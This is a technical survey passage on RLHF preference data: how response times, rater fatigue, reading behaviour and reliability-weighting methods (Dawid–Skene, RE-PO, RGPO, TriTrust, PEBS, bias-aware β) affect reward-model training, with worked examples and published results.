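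Echenique and colleagues address a different problem, that of raters who disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer response A with a drift of 1, and the other 40 prefer B with a drift of 2. With b = 1, A wins about 54% of the comparisons, but the average drift favours B by 0.2, because B's supporters feel twice as strongly. Choices alone can't recover that average, however many the developer collects. Times can, because B's supporters decide faster. The method needs no names, and it works even if each rater judges only once. (Whether strong feelings should outvote a majority is a separate question that no statistical method can settle.)

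To test it on real people, the researchers used 13,793 choices by 98 participants between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. They first estimated each person's trade-off between amount and delay from that person's choices, and used the average as the target. They then estimated the average again, ignoring who had made each choice. With 5,000 choices, the direction of this estimate was about 3.6 degrees from the target when they included response times, and about 6.5 degrees when they used choices alone. The improvement is real but small, and the participants were comparing two numbers, with very little to read.

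Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to adapt a reward model to a new person from a few of that person's comparisons, without retraining. They prove that a simple one-layer version can't do this correctly for everyone from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, and that adding response times removes this limitation. They also note that one person's preferences can shift over time. In principle, a similar system might adapt separately to a rater's morning and evening, but it would not distinguish a change in state from a change in values.

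### Fast because sure, or fast because careless

All these methods treat a fast choice as a strong preference, whereas people who check the quality of ratings usually treat it as a warning. Both readings fit the drift-diffusion model, since a high drift and a low threshold both shorten decisions. But the learning methods give the fast judgment more influence, while a quality check might throw it out.

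If a developer assumes that all three raters in the table have a threshold of 1 and divides average choice by average time, the estimated preference strength is 1 for the rested rater, 2 for the hurried rater and 0.5 for the tired rater. The hurried rater's estimate is twice the rested rater's, even though the hurried rater's true preference is no stronger and the hurried rater picks the worse response more than twice as often. The tired rater would lose influence, which a developer might welcome, but only because poor attention lowers the estimate just as a mild preference would.

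Echenique and colleagues estimate the threshold from the fastest responses in the pool, assuming that all raters share it. They prove that if raters' thresholds differ, the estimate approaches the lowest one in the pool as the data grow. A small group of hurried raters can therefore determine the threshold used for everyone.

The method gives faster choices more weight. With a threshold of 1, a choice made in 0.3 time units has a weight of 2.3, one made in 0.76 units (the rested rater's average time) has a weight of 0.38, and one made in 2 units has a weight of about 0.004. If hurried raters pull the estimated threshold down to 0.5, the weight of a choice made in 0.76 units falls to almost zero. Averaged over all the times the rested rater might take, the estimate of that rater's drift would be about 0.12 instead of 1, while the estimate for the hurried rater would be correct.

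Now suppose that 60 rested raters prefer A and 40 hurried raters prefer B, all with a true drift of 1. The true average drift is 0.2 in favour of A, and A wins 64% of the comparisons. The method would estimate an average of 0.33 in favour of B, whereas standard training, which doesn't use response times, would correctly favour A.

That case is extreme because the two groups' caution differs by half and they happen to disagree. Echenique and colleagues show that the estimate stays roughly accurate when thresholds are close together. They also suggest estimating a separate threshold for each known group, such as each type of task or rating interface. Responses could also be grouped by how many hours into a shift the rater was. But the developer would then need to know when each rater started work, which gives up some of the anonymity that makes the method attractive. The developer would also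 have to assume that all raters in the same hour of a shift are equally cautious.

ResponseRank compares each rater only with themselves, which accounts for some people being naturally faster than others but not for a rater whose speed changes during the day. A rater might take about a minute over each comparison in the morning and twenty seconds in the last hour of work. Ranking all of these judgments together by speed would treat nearly all the late ones as stronger preferences than the morning ones. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues allow for grouping by session as well as by rater, and grouping by hour would prevent this mistake. But it would also discard the information that the rater had sped up, which is useful for detecting fatigue.

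Gold questions offer a way to tell why a rater has sped up. If the rater still answers moderately difficult ones correctly, the work has probably become easier for them, perhaps through practice. If accuracy drops along with response time, haste is the better explanation. A drop in response time is therefore a reason to check the rater's answers, which are the basis for judging quality.

### Watching how raters read

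Total response time doesn't show whether a rater was reading, hesitating or away from the task. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what raters did during that time. They had 300 people judge ten comparisons each, so that three people judged each of 1,000 comparisons from the "helpful" part of Anthropic's public preference data. The software blurred all the text except where the rater held the mouse, so raters had to move the mouse over the text to read it. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, contains the order in which raters visited the prompt and the two responses and how long they spent on each word.

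People reread text in 54% of judgments. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38% and to the one they rejected in 25%, which suggests that they were confirming a decision more than testing it. Many didn't finish reading, and the average number of words skipped was about 22 in the rejected response and 16 in the chosen one, mostly towards the end. They could easily miss a serious mistake in the last paragraph of a long answer.

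de Langis and colleagues then compared raters who agreed about a pair with raters who disagreed.

| Reading behaviour | Link with agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| Going back to a section already read | More common among raters who agreed |
| Looping back and forth between the two responses | More common among raters who disagreed |
| Number of moves between sections | 2.42 when raters agreed, 2.56 when they disagreed |
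| Reading time per word | 315 milliseconds when raters agreed, 338 when they disagreed |
| Share of words read | No clear difference (58% and 57%) |

Slower reading went with disagreement, as expected if close calls take longer. This result fits the learning methods better than the quality checkers' view. De Langis and colleagues still suggest flagging unusually fast reading as possibly low in quality. That may be sensible for extreme cases, and they discarded the 1.9% of judgments in which the rater had read less than a tenth of the words. But the comparison of agreement doesn't support a stricter rule, because faster readers agreed slightly more often.

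They also suggest flagging people who re-read repeatedly as possibly unsure, although re-reading went with higher agreement. Both could be right if looking back once reflects care and re-reading repeatedly reflects doubt. A program would have to distinguish the two in each judgment rather than label people as re-readers, because most looked back in only some of their ten judgments.

None of these signals could classify a single judgment. The gap in reading time is about 7%, or six seconds over two responses of average length, and the gap in the number of moves between sections is around a seventh of the standard deviation. The analysis also didn't separate the effect of the rater from that of the material. A difficult pair could make everyone read slowly and disagree, whether or not they were careful. Agreement is a weak proxy for quality here, since raters agreed only modestly overall and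 matched the original labels 59% of the time.

PreferRead provides little evidence about fatigue, because each person judged only ten pairs. If the same people used its interface for several hours, a developer could see whether they began to skip more of each response or stopped looking back, and could compare those changes with their answers to repeated items. However, some people who tried the interface complained that it slowed their reading.

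### Hours worked, self-reports, eyes and brain signals

The signals so far come from the judgments themselves. Others aim at the rater's condition more directly, and they differ greatly in cost and intrusiveness. (The section "Law, privacy and discrimination in screening raters by mental state" covers whether a company may collect them.)

Time on shift is the easiest signal to collect, because any rating platform can log when a person started and how many comparisons they have done since. But the log measures tiredness only indirectly. It doesn't record a bad night's sleep, a second job or an argument at breakfast, and it doesn't show whether someone flags after two hours or is still fresh after six. As the field evidence on labelling showed, no one has established whether, or how fast, preference raters' performance declines, so the error rate of hours worked as a measure of state is unknown.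 They may be most useful for deciding when to insert repeated items.

Asking raters how tired they are takes only seconds with a one-question scale, but people are poor judges of lasting tiredness. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) restricted healthy adults to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. The participants' attention kept getting worse, while their own ratings of sleepiness rose at first and then changed little. By the end they were badly impaired and largely unaware of it. A rater who is always short of sleep might therefore honestly report feeling normal.

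In the experiment on teaching people preference rules, subjects rated their focus overall but not for each comparison. They also had nothing to lose by answering honestly. Contractors who expected to lose work if they said they were tired would have a reason to say they felt fine, and a developer could then learn very little from an error rate measured in a laboratory.

Eye tracking records where people look and for how long, down to single words. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona et al., 2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people while they evaluated language-model responses, so the equipment works with this kind of task. The study aimed to relate reading patterns to preferences, not to detect tired readers. Accurate tracking needs special hardware and usually a laboratory visit. De Langis and colleagues rejected webcams because their frame rate and calibration are generally too poor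 to follow the small eye movements of reading.

A camera can measure how often a person's eyelids droop. Dinges and Grace (1998) found in *PERCLOS* that this measure tracked lapses of attention in people who were losing sleep. It suits truck drivers, for whom the danger is nodding off, but it can miss a rater who is wide awake and has stopped checking facts.

Brain recordings have the most impressive accuracy figures. *Feasibility and Pragmatics of Classifying Working Memory Load with an Electroencephalograph* (Grimes, Tan and colleagues, 2008) reports up to 99% accuracy in distinguishing two levels of mental load using scalp electrodes, and up to 88% for four levels. The experimenters set the load themselves in a memory task, so they knew the correct labels. Nobody sets the load when a rater compares two essays, so a developer would have no correct labels for training or checking the classifier.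 High mental load is also ambiguous, since a rater working hard on a difficult pair may be doing exactly what the developer wants.

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when the state it detects is uncommon. Suppose that raters make 10% of their judgments while seriously tired, and that a detector classifies both tired and rested raters correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 judgments, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 made by tired raters and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 made by rested ones, so half of the flagged judgments would come from rested raters. Since a tired rater often still picks the better response, far fewer than half of the flagged judgments would be wrong.

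## Weighting raters by estimated reliability

A developer who doubts a judgment can give it less weight instead of discarding it. Statisticians have long weighted people's votes by how often those people seem to be right, and several recent methods apply this idea to preference training. These methods estimate the reliability of each rater or each label, but none estimates how a rater's reliability changes during the day.

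### Dropping, weighting and lowering β

There are three simple ways to make a judgment count for less. A developer can drop it, multiply its term in the loss by a reliability weight w between 0 and 1, or lower the rationality parameter β inside the term:

loss weight: −w log σ(r(A) − r(B))

lower β: −log σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Dropping a judgment is the same as giving it a weight of zero. When two responses have equal scores, a weight of 0.5 and a β of 0.5 both halve the gradient that a choice applies to the score gap, but they lead to different final scores. A 73% preference for A, as in the first section's example, implies a gap of one point with β = 1 and two points with β = 0.5. If β stays at 1 and every judgment gets a weight of 0.5, the loss is halved but its minimum doesn't move, so the gap is still one point. Lowering the weight is like having fewer judgments, whereas lowering β means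 assuming that the raters often miss real differences.

The choice matters most when careful and careless raters judge the same pair. In the table, A is truly one point better than B. Careful raters (β = 1) make half the judgments and choose A 73% of the time, while careless raters (β = 0.5) make the other half and choose A 62% of the time.

| Treatment of the careless raters | Fitted score gap (true gap: 1) |
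|---|---|
| Counted equally | 0.74 |
| Loss weight of 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Dropped | 1.00, from half of the judgments |
| β set to 0.5 | 1.00, from all of the judgments |

Lowering β works best here, but only because the developer has the right value. If the developer mistakenly set β to 0.25, any pair that only careless raters had judged would get a gap of 2. A loss weight that is too low wastes data but can't inflate a gap this way. Dropping the careless raters would remove the pairs that only they had judged from the dataset.

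### Estimating reliability without an answer key

All three treatments require an estimate of each rater's reliability. Gold questions can provide one, but only where somebody already knows the answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to manage without them. Their problem was patient records, in which observers make errors and the patient's true response may be unavailable. The method, expectation-maximisation (EM), alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the observers:

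1. Guess the true answer to each question, for example by taking the majority's choice.
2. Score each observer against those guesses.
3. Use the scores to recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to observers who scored well.
4. Score the observers again, counting agreement with an answer that is 70% probable as 0.7 of a correct answer, and repeat until the figures settle.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal judge the same 100 comparisons. They all agree on 60, Ana is outvoted on 5, Ben on 5 and Cal on 30. Scored by how often they match the majority, Ana and Ben each get 95% and Cal gets 70%. Cal's score is too high because his vote decides the majority whenever Ana and Ben disagree. The next round corrects for this by weighting each vote by its rater's score. Where Ana is outvoted, her vote and Ben's cancel out, leaving only Cal's, so the majority has a 70% chance of being right.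 Where Cal is outvoted, the majority has a 99% chance. The new scores are 94.7% for Ana and Ben and 67.1% for Cal, and further rounds settle at 94.7% and 66.8%.

This simplified version assumes that each rater is equally accurate whether A or B is better. The full method estimates a separate error rate for each combination of true and recorded answer, so it can distinguish a rater who calls too many ties from one who picks the wrong response. Dawid and Skene call EM a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that make the recorded answers most probable. These match the raters' real error rates only if the method's assumptions hold, most importantly that raters make their mistakes independently.

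### How much each vote should count

Step 3 is a weighted vote. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. If a rater who is right with probability p then chooses A, the odds that A is better are multiplied by p/(1 − p). Each further independent vote multiplies the odds again, so the logarithms add up, and the best weight for a rater's vote is:

log(p/(1 − p))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20. A rater who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and five of them together get 2.03, slightly less than the one better rater. If the better rater picks A and the other five pick B, A has a 54% chance of being better. A sixth 60% rater picking B would make B more likely to be better. Weighting votes by accuracy itself would wrongly favor B even with five, by 3.0 to 0.9.

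A rater with an estimated accuracy of 50% gets a weight of zero. Below 50% the weight is negative, so that rater's vote for A counts as evidence for B.

### Learning reliability during training

In many preference datasets, only one person judges each comparison, so there is no vote to weigh. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, solve this by using the language model in training as an extra voter. For each recorded choice, they calculate the probability w that it is correct:

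w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Here p is the model's current probability for the recorded choice, and η is the rater's estimated reliability. With Bradley–Terry probabilities, this is again the optimal vote, because the log-odds of w equal the score gap in favour of the choice plus the rater's weight, log(η/(1 − η)). Training then weights the loss for the recorded choice by w and the loss for the opposite choice by 1 − w. The rater's new η is the average of w over their choices.

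If the model scores A one point above B, w is 0.96 for a rater with η = 0.9 who picks A. For a rater with η = 0.6 who picks B, w is only 0.36, so training treats that choice mainly as evidence for A. If a rater with η = 0.9 picked B, w would be 0.77.

The headline results do not test the weighting of raters, because the main datasets had no rater identifiers and Cao and colleagues treated every label as the work of one "virtual" rater. With this setup, the length-controlled win rate of one of their models on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. (On this benchmark, an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, and the length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.) The best-scoring settings produced that 7-point gain, while other starting values for η, or other speeds for updating it, gave gains of 1.6 to 4.9 points.

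Cao and colleagues also ran the method on MultiPref, with a separate η for each of its 227 human raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset to test Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which draws on the several judgments for each comparison. Each team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ordinary DPO and with its own method, and the table shows the results.

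| | Length-controlled win rate, DPO → new method | Raw win rate, DPO → new method |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 36.7% → 41.1% | 39.3% → 44.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | 35.6% → 38.3% | 39.5% → 40.7% |

Huang and colleagues got their largest gain on MultiPref with another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and SimPO, a variant of DPO. The length-controlled win rate rose from 73.1% to 80.1% and the raw win rate from 69.1% to 85.4%. Both teams trained on real raters' judgments but used an AI judge to determine win rates, and neither had an independent measure of which raters were reliable. Cao and colleagues did not report a MultiPref run in which all 227 raters shared one η, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from distinguishing between raters and how much from correcting labels that were implausible under the model.

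RGPO first applies Dawid and Skene's method to three possible answers: A is better, B is better, or they tie. It drops the comparisons whose most probable answer is a tie and gives the rest a loss weight:

weight = ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1)

The agreement score s is 1 when all raters who expressed a preference chose the same response, and 0 when the reliability-weighted vote is evenly split. The constant λ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With λ = 1, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51. Even the most divided comparisons therefore get more than half the weight of unanimous ones.

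Such mild weighting adds little. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the length-controlled win rate fell only from 38.3% to 37.5%. When they removed the reliability estimates, the rate fell to 35.8%, almost the same as for ordinary DPO. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing new labels and dropping ties. Ties made up 29% of comparisons, up from 12% under a simple vote. Dropping the comparisons with the lowest confidence, as reported by raters, worked less well, with a win rate of 36.1%.

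RGPO also improved most results on HelpSteer2, although that dataset doesn't identify its raters. The researchers used each judgment's position in the list instead, so "rater 1" was whoever's judgment came first. Scoring patterns differed between positions, which they took as a sign that position carried useful information. A simpler explanation for the improvement is that much of RGPO's benefit comes from removing comparisons on which raters disagreed, and that doesn't require knowing who the raters were.

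### Reversing a rater's votes

A rater who misreads the scale and consistently marks the worse response as better provides as much information as a good rater, once someone notices. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, designed a method called TriTrust to use such judgments. It gives each rater k a trust value α, which acts as a personal β that can be negative:

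P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(α_k(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores and the trust values together. A rater's trust value, α, rises if their choices agree with the current scores and tends towards zero if their choices are unrelated to the scores. If their choices consistently contradict the scores, α becomes negative and their votes count in reverse.

Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the formula can't determine whether most raters are right or exactly wrong. TriTrust settles this by starting with equal scores and equal trust, which lets the larger group of raters set the direction. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one who always leaned the wrong way, it found the right direction every time, but it never did so with one reliable rater and three who leaned the wrong way.

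Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots on choices from four simulated raters, one of them adversarial. On a task of sweeping an object into place, robots trained with TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, roughly twice as often as those trained with the best competing method. The competing methods were designed for occasional bad labels, not for a rater whose labels are consistently reversed. In a separate test with two reliable raters, two who guessed and one adversary, TriTrust also learned faster than a version based on Dawid and Skene's error model and reached a higher score.

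No human raters took part in any of these tests. Fatigue is also an unlikely cause of consistently reversed choices, since a tired rater who guesses would get a trust value near zero. Among real raters, a negative value might indicate a misread instruction or a sincere minority view, and reversing the second would train the model on the opposite of what the person believes. (The section "Whether the rested judgment is the one to learn from" covers the harm that weighting can do to minority views.)

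### Without rater identities

Many public datasets don't record who made each judgment. One response is to make the reward model more stable without reweighting the raters. Xue, An and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, using 100 simulated raters who had different values of β and reversed up to 20% of their choices. They kept the reward model's internal representation close to a fixed distribution, which narrows the range of its scores. They also combined several reward models, giving more weight to the more confident ones. This recovered much of the performance that simulated robots had lost to the imperfect feedback.

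Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give every comparison its own weight w, based on how strongly the model in training disagrees with the label. They model the label as correct with probability w and reversed with probability 1 − w, so a weight of 0.5 makes it uninformative and a weight of 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label by more than a cut-off c. Beyond the cut-off, the first update sets:

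w = λ(1 + m) / (2m(1 + λ)), with m = tanh(z/2) and λ = e^c − 1

Here z is the size of the contradiction, in units of the typical spread of the model's score gaps. With c = 0.85, the value used in the language-model experiments, a label with z = 2 gets a weight of 0.66. Later updates can lower the weight further, but in those experiments the weights stayed above 0.5, so the method discounted suspect labels without reversing any.

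The experiments used 19,852 comparisons, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels reversed at random. An AI judge compared each trained model with one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. With 30% of labels reversed, ordinary DPO won 34.5% of contests and the weighted method won 55.1%. The weighted method also won 52.8% when no labels were reversed, so the reversed labels don't explain all of its advantage.

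The method was poor at identifying those errors. It reduced the weight of only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11–13% of the others, and at least half of the labels it down-weighted had not been reversed. Some of this is unavoidable. Luo and colleagues show that someone who knew the true score gap, and thought a label was equally likely to be reversed or not, would still misjudge it with probability 1/(1 + e^|gap|), which is 27% for a gap of one point and 5% for a gap of three. Hundreds of labels from the same person can show how often they make mistakes, even though a single label contains too little evidence to show whether it is one.

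### Correcting how raters use a scale

Raters who give scores can also disagree because they use the scale differently. One might give a poor answer 40 and an excellent one 60, while another gives the same answers 5 and 95. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this without treating either rater as less reliable. He models each rater's score as a slope times the reward model's score, plus an offset that captures general generosity. Because a few ratings give a poor estimate of a person's slope, he blends it with the average for all raters:

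slope used = ω × rater's own slope + (1 − ω) × average slope

ω = τ²/(τ² + V)

τ² is the variance of the true slopes between raters, and V is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate, which shrinks as the rater gives more scores. A rater with few ratings gets nearly the average slope, and a rater with many keeps their own. The offset works in the same way.

Raj tested the method on scores from 1,394 real participants in PRISM. The typical error in predicting a person's scores fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale, a reduction of 8.6%. The method made predictions slightly worse at around three ratings per person and began to help at five. Using each person's own figures without blending required 20 ratings to break even. The method improved predictions for 72% of people and worsened them for 28%.

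The correction matters much less for comparisons. Correcting the offset alone accounted for 7.5 of the 8.6 percentage points, but the offset adds the same amount to both responses' scores, so it cancels out in a comparison. The slope affects the size of a score gap, much as β does, but a positive slope can't change which response scores higher, so the reward model ordered 68.3% of pairs correctly both before and after the correction. On MultiPref, whose raters chose between responses, the error fell by only 0.5%, although Raj's formula had predicted 18%.

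### Raters with few judgments

Reliability estimates are unstable for raters who have judged few comparisons. Huang and colleagues estimated that most raters in MultiPref had scores between 0.5 and 0.8, but some scored below 0.4, which the researchers traced mainly to raters who had labelled very few comparisons. A developer who dismissed everyone below 0.4 would mainly have dismissed these raters, whether or not they were careless.

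The optimal vote makes this problem worse. A rater who happens to match the accepted answer ten times out of ten has an estimated accuracy of 100% and so an infinite weight. Raj's blending formula can remedy this if the developer applies it to accuracy instead of slope. Suppose the raters in a pool average 80%, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of five percentage points. After ten gold questions, ω is only 0.14, so a rater who got five right would have an estimated accuracy of 76% rather than 50%. After 100 questions ω is 0.61, and after 1,000 it is 0.94. These figures depend on the assumed spread, which a developer would have to estimate from the whole pool.

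### Shared errors mistaken for the truth

Without known answers, a method that estimates reliability can only measure agreement with other raters or with the model, so raters who make the same mistake as many others appear accurate.

Suppose five people judge a set of pairs in which the longer response is better half of the time. Three always pick the longer one without reading either, and the other two read carefully and are right 90% of the time. The longer response wins every vote, so the three careless raters score 100% for agreement with the majority. The careful raters agree with the majority on 90% of the pairs where the longer response is better and 10% of those where it is worse, so they score 50% and get a weight of zero. Repeating Dawid and Skene's steps doesn't help, because each round produces the same labels and weights.

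Using the model as a voter doesn't avoid the problem, since the model has learned from the same raters. Cao and colleagues prove that their method finds each rater's true reliability if the model's probabilities are already correct, but they acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. In their experiment, they took GPT-4o's labels as the truth, reversed some at random, and found that the estimated reliabilities closely followed the real ones. This was an easier test, because a model can average out random errors.

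Luo and colleagues simulated a harder case, in which errors depended on a feature unrelated to quality, as they would if raters favoured longer responses. Most of the bias remained after weighting. The angle between the learned preference and the true one was 0.59 with ordinary training and 0.57 with their weights, compared with 0.15 when training on the correct labels.

Gold questions can remove the circularity if some of them test for the shared habit. A developer could fix the weights of a few raters whose accuracy is known from such questions, then estimate the other raters' weights relative to theirs.

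### One weight for a whole day

A rater might be right 90% of the time in the morning and 60% in the afternoon. If they make half of their judgments in each, a method that estimates one reliability per person will estimate 75% and give every judgment a log-odds weight of 1.10. The right weights are 2.20 in the morning and 0.41 in the afternoon. A morning judgment should count as much as two judgments from colleagues who are right 75% of the time, and an afternoon judgment should count less than half as much as one.

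Hosseini and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which a rater gave reversed answers on a random quarter or half of the comparisons and reliable answers on the rest. The rater's trust value ended up near zero or slightly positive, so the method largely ignored the reliable answers as well as the reversed ones. They list context-dependent trust as future work.

RE-PO updates its estimate of each rater's reliability throughout training, but these updates don't track how the rater's reliability changes over time, because they follow the order in which the training program draws batches rather than the order in which the rater worked. The same batch can include a judgment from nine in the morning and one from five in the afternoon.

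Raj's results suggest that people's use of a scale is fairly stable, at least in PRISM. When he fitted the corrections to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the error still fell by 7.6%. But PRISM participants gave at most 144 ratings each, and a rater's accuracy could change over a long shift even if their use of the scale doesn't.

### What session weights would require

To estimate a weight for each session, a developer would have to store the rater's identifier and the time with every comparison. Each session would also need some evidence of quality, from gold questions, repeated items or comparisons that other people have judged. Those people should have judged them at different times of day, since raters who are tired at the same hour may make the same mistakes. The software would also have to assign comparisons to sessions at random, because otherwise a run of difficult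 ones in the afternoon would look like fatigue.

Even then, each session would contain few judgments, so the developer would have to blend the session's estimate with the rater's usual accuracy. The developer can adapt Raj's formula by using τ² for the variance between one rater's sessions and V for the uncertainty in a single session's estimate. The number of gold questions needed depends on how much the rater's accuracy really varies between sessions. The table gives the number at which the session's result and the rater's average of 75% get equal weight (ω = 0.5).

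| Standard deviation of accuracy between sessions | Gold questions per session |
|---|---|
| 15 percentage points, as in the example above | About 8 |
| 10 percentage points | About 19 |
| 5 percentage points | 75 |

Eight questions are affordable. At the five minutes a pair that people took to compare short stories, 75 would take more than six hours, leaving little of the shift for real work. Session weights are therefore practical only if accuracy varies widely, and no published study has measured that variation in preference raters. A developer could reduce the cost by pooling sessions of the same kind, such as all of a rater's ninth hours, and estimating one weight for each kind. (The section "Weighting single comparisons by the conditions of judgment" covers methods that use such conditions directly.)

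## Weighting single comparisons by the conditions of judgment

Pooling all of a rater's ninth hours still gives one weight to everything judged in them, from a two-line joke to two pages of code. A finer method gives each comparison i its own rationality parameter:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(βᵢ(r(A) − r(B)))

β can then be high for a short pair judged at ten in the morning and low for a long one judged in a hurry.

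A developer can't estimate every βᵢ from the choices alone, because there would be as many unknown values as labels. Luo and colleagues, who give every comparison its own weight, face this problem, and their method works only if most comparisons are reliable. Otherwise, β has to depend on further information about the judgment, which standard training data rarely includes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects feedback but is missing from the training data, and a rater's hours on shift are an example.

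### Adjusting for expected unreliability

Reward models often reward length or agreement with the user more than factual accuracy. In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) attributed this to unreliable feedback from raters who lack the knowledge or resources to judge the responses, or who have cognitive biases. They adjusted the Bradley–Terry model according to how well they expected a rater's feedback to match the rater's true preferences. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained by existing methods did. Researchers sometimes call this approach reliability-aware preference learning.

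Weighting comparisons by the conditions of judgment can work because a reward model applies what it learns on one prompt to others. Suppose raters choose the accurate answer when facts are easy to check and the longer answer when they aren't. If β is lower for the hard-to-check pairs, the model learns how much accuracy counts mostly from the easy ones and applies that to every prompt.

According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the signals in this earlier work included clicks, time spent and a model's prediction of difficulty. Time spent is hard to interpret because response times are "often noisy and confounded" (Kaufmann and colleagues). Horter and colleagues object that such signals describe the situation and not the choice, so a rater who sees through a misleading question loses as much influence as one who is misled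 by it.

### Asking a language model about the choice

Horter and colleagues therefore base β on the response the rater chose. They focus on cognitive biases, the predictable errors people make when relying on mental shortcuts. In a well-known example, people read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

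For each comparison, a language model acting as a judge estimates D, the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The logistic function is the same σ as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around it. On the larger of their two datasets, Horter and colleagues used θ = 0.40 and k = 30. With these values, β falls from 0.95 at D = 0.30 to 0.05 at D = 0.50, so it is close to one below that range and close to zero above it. A rater who correctly answers that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller keeps a high β even though the question misleads most people.

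Suppose four raters answer the Linda question. Three choose the biased answer, with D = 0.50, and one chooses the correct answer, with D = 0.30. The reward model initially gives both answers the same score, so it assigns each choice a probability of 0.5. Each label's effect on the score gap is proportional to β times the probability of the other choice.

| | Push towards the biased answer | Push towards the correct answer | Score gap that best fits the four labels |
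|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 for every label | 3 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.1 points for the biased answer |
| β from the judge | 3 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.075 | 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 | 2.5 points for the correct answer |

The first training step therefore moves the scores towards the correct answer when β comes from the judge, and towards the biased answer when every label has the same β.

The correction works only because one rater chose the correct answer. If all four had chosen the biased one, the reward model would still learn to prefer it, though more slowly with a β of 0.05, since β can't fall below zero. When only one rater has judged a pair, there is no other label to outweigh a biased one.

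### Results on constructed labels

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to elicit cognitive biases. The smaller set has 205 questions about eight biases, and the larger, which was built to test language models, has about 29,000 questions about 29 biases. For each question, the researchers paired the correct or least biased answer with one showing the bias. They wrote the preference labels themselves, marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the other. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train the language model Mistral-7B, and then tested Mistral-7B on questions it had not seen.

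| Share of correct answers | Larger dataset (2,900 test questions) | Smaller dataset (21 test questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.4% | About 41% |
| After training with a fixed or random β | About 2% | 9–10% |
| After training with β from the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The collapse to about 2% is less surprising given that three out of four labels favoured the biased answer. With such labels, any fixed β gives that answer the higher score, and reinforcement learning widens the gap. The penalty for moving away from the starting model was also weak (0.04), so it did little to limit the shift. The fixed-β models show how harmful the labels were, but they are weak baselines for judging a method that has a second assessment of every label.

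The comparison with the untrained model is more demanding. The judge-based method beat it by 25 points on the larger dataset and by 8 points on the smaller one, though the 8-point gap could easily be chance with 21 questions. A second language model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on the larger dataset. When the labels were worse, with five biased labels for every correct one, Mistral-7B still reached 53.5%. Its score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, barely changed.

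No human made any of these choices, so the experiment didn't test tired, hurried or distressed raters. Horter and colleagues cite research showing that people rely more on mental shortcuts under time pressure, which plausibly connects the method to rater state. But they didn't vary time pressure or measure whether D rises with it. Every question also had an answer that the researchers could treat as correct.

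### How much the judge contributed

One version of the experiment gave every question one biased label and one correct label. The two labels cancel out, so together they contain no information about which answer is better. Training with a fixed β gave 47.9% accuracy, close to guessing, but training with β from the judge gave 82.7%. All of that improvement must have come from the judge and the known answers used to adjust it. The judge identified the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time on a separate set of questions, so the trained model was about as accurate as the judge.

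The method of estimating D explains the similarity. Horter and colleagues gave the judge, another version of Mistral-7B, both answers and asked it to pick the more biased one, presenting each pair in both orders to offset position bias. When one answer is correct and the other shows a bias, picking the more biased answer also identifies the correct one. A developer could train on the judge's picks alone, but Horter and colleagues didn't test this, so their results can't show whether the raters' labels add anything.

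Results for individual biases show the same pattern. On the 21 biases where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the trained model's accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with fixed-β training. On the four where the judge was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues note that even these inaccurate judges did not make performance worse, but the fixed-β models were already so inaccurate that their performance could hardly have fallen further. For those four biases, the developer would probably have done better not to train at all.

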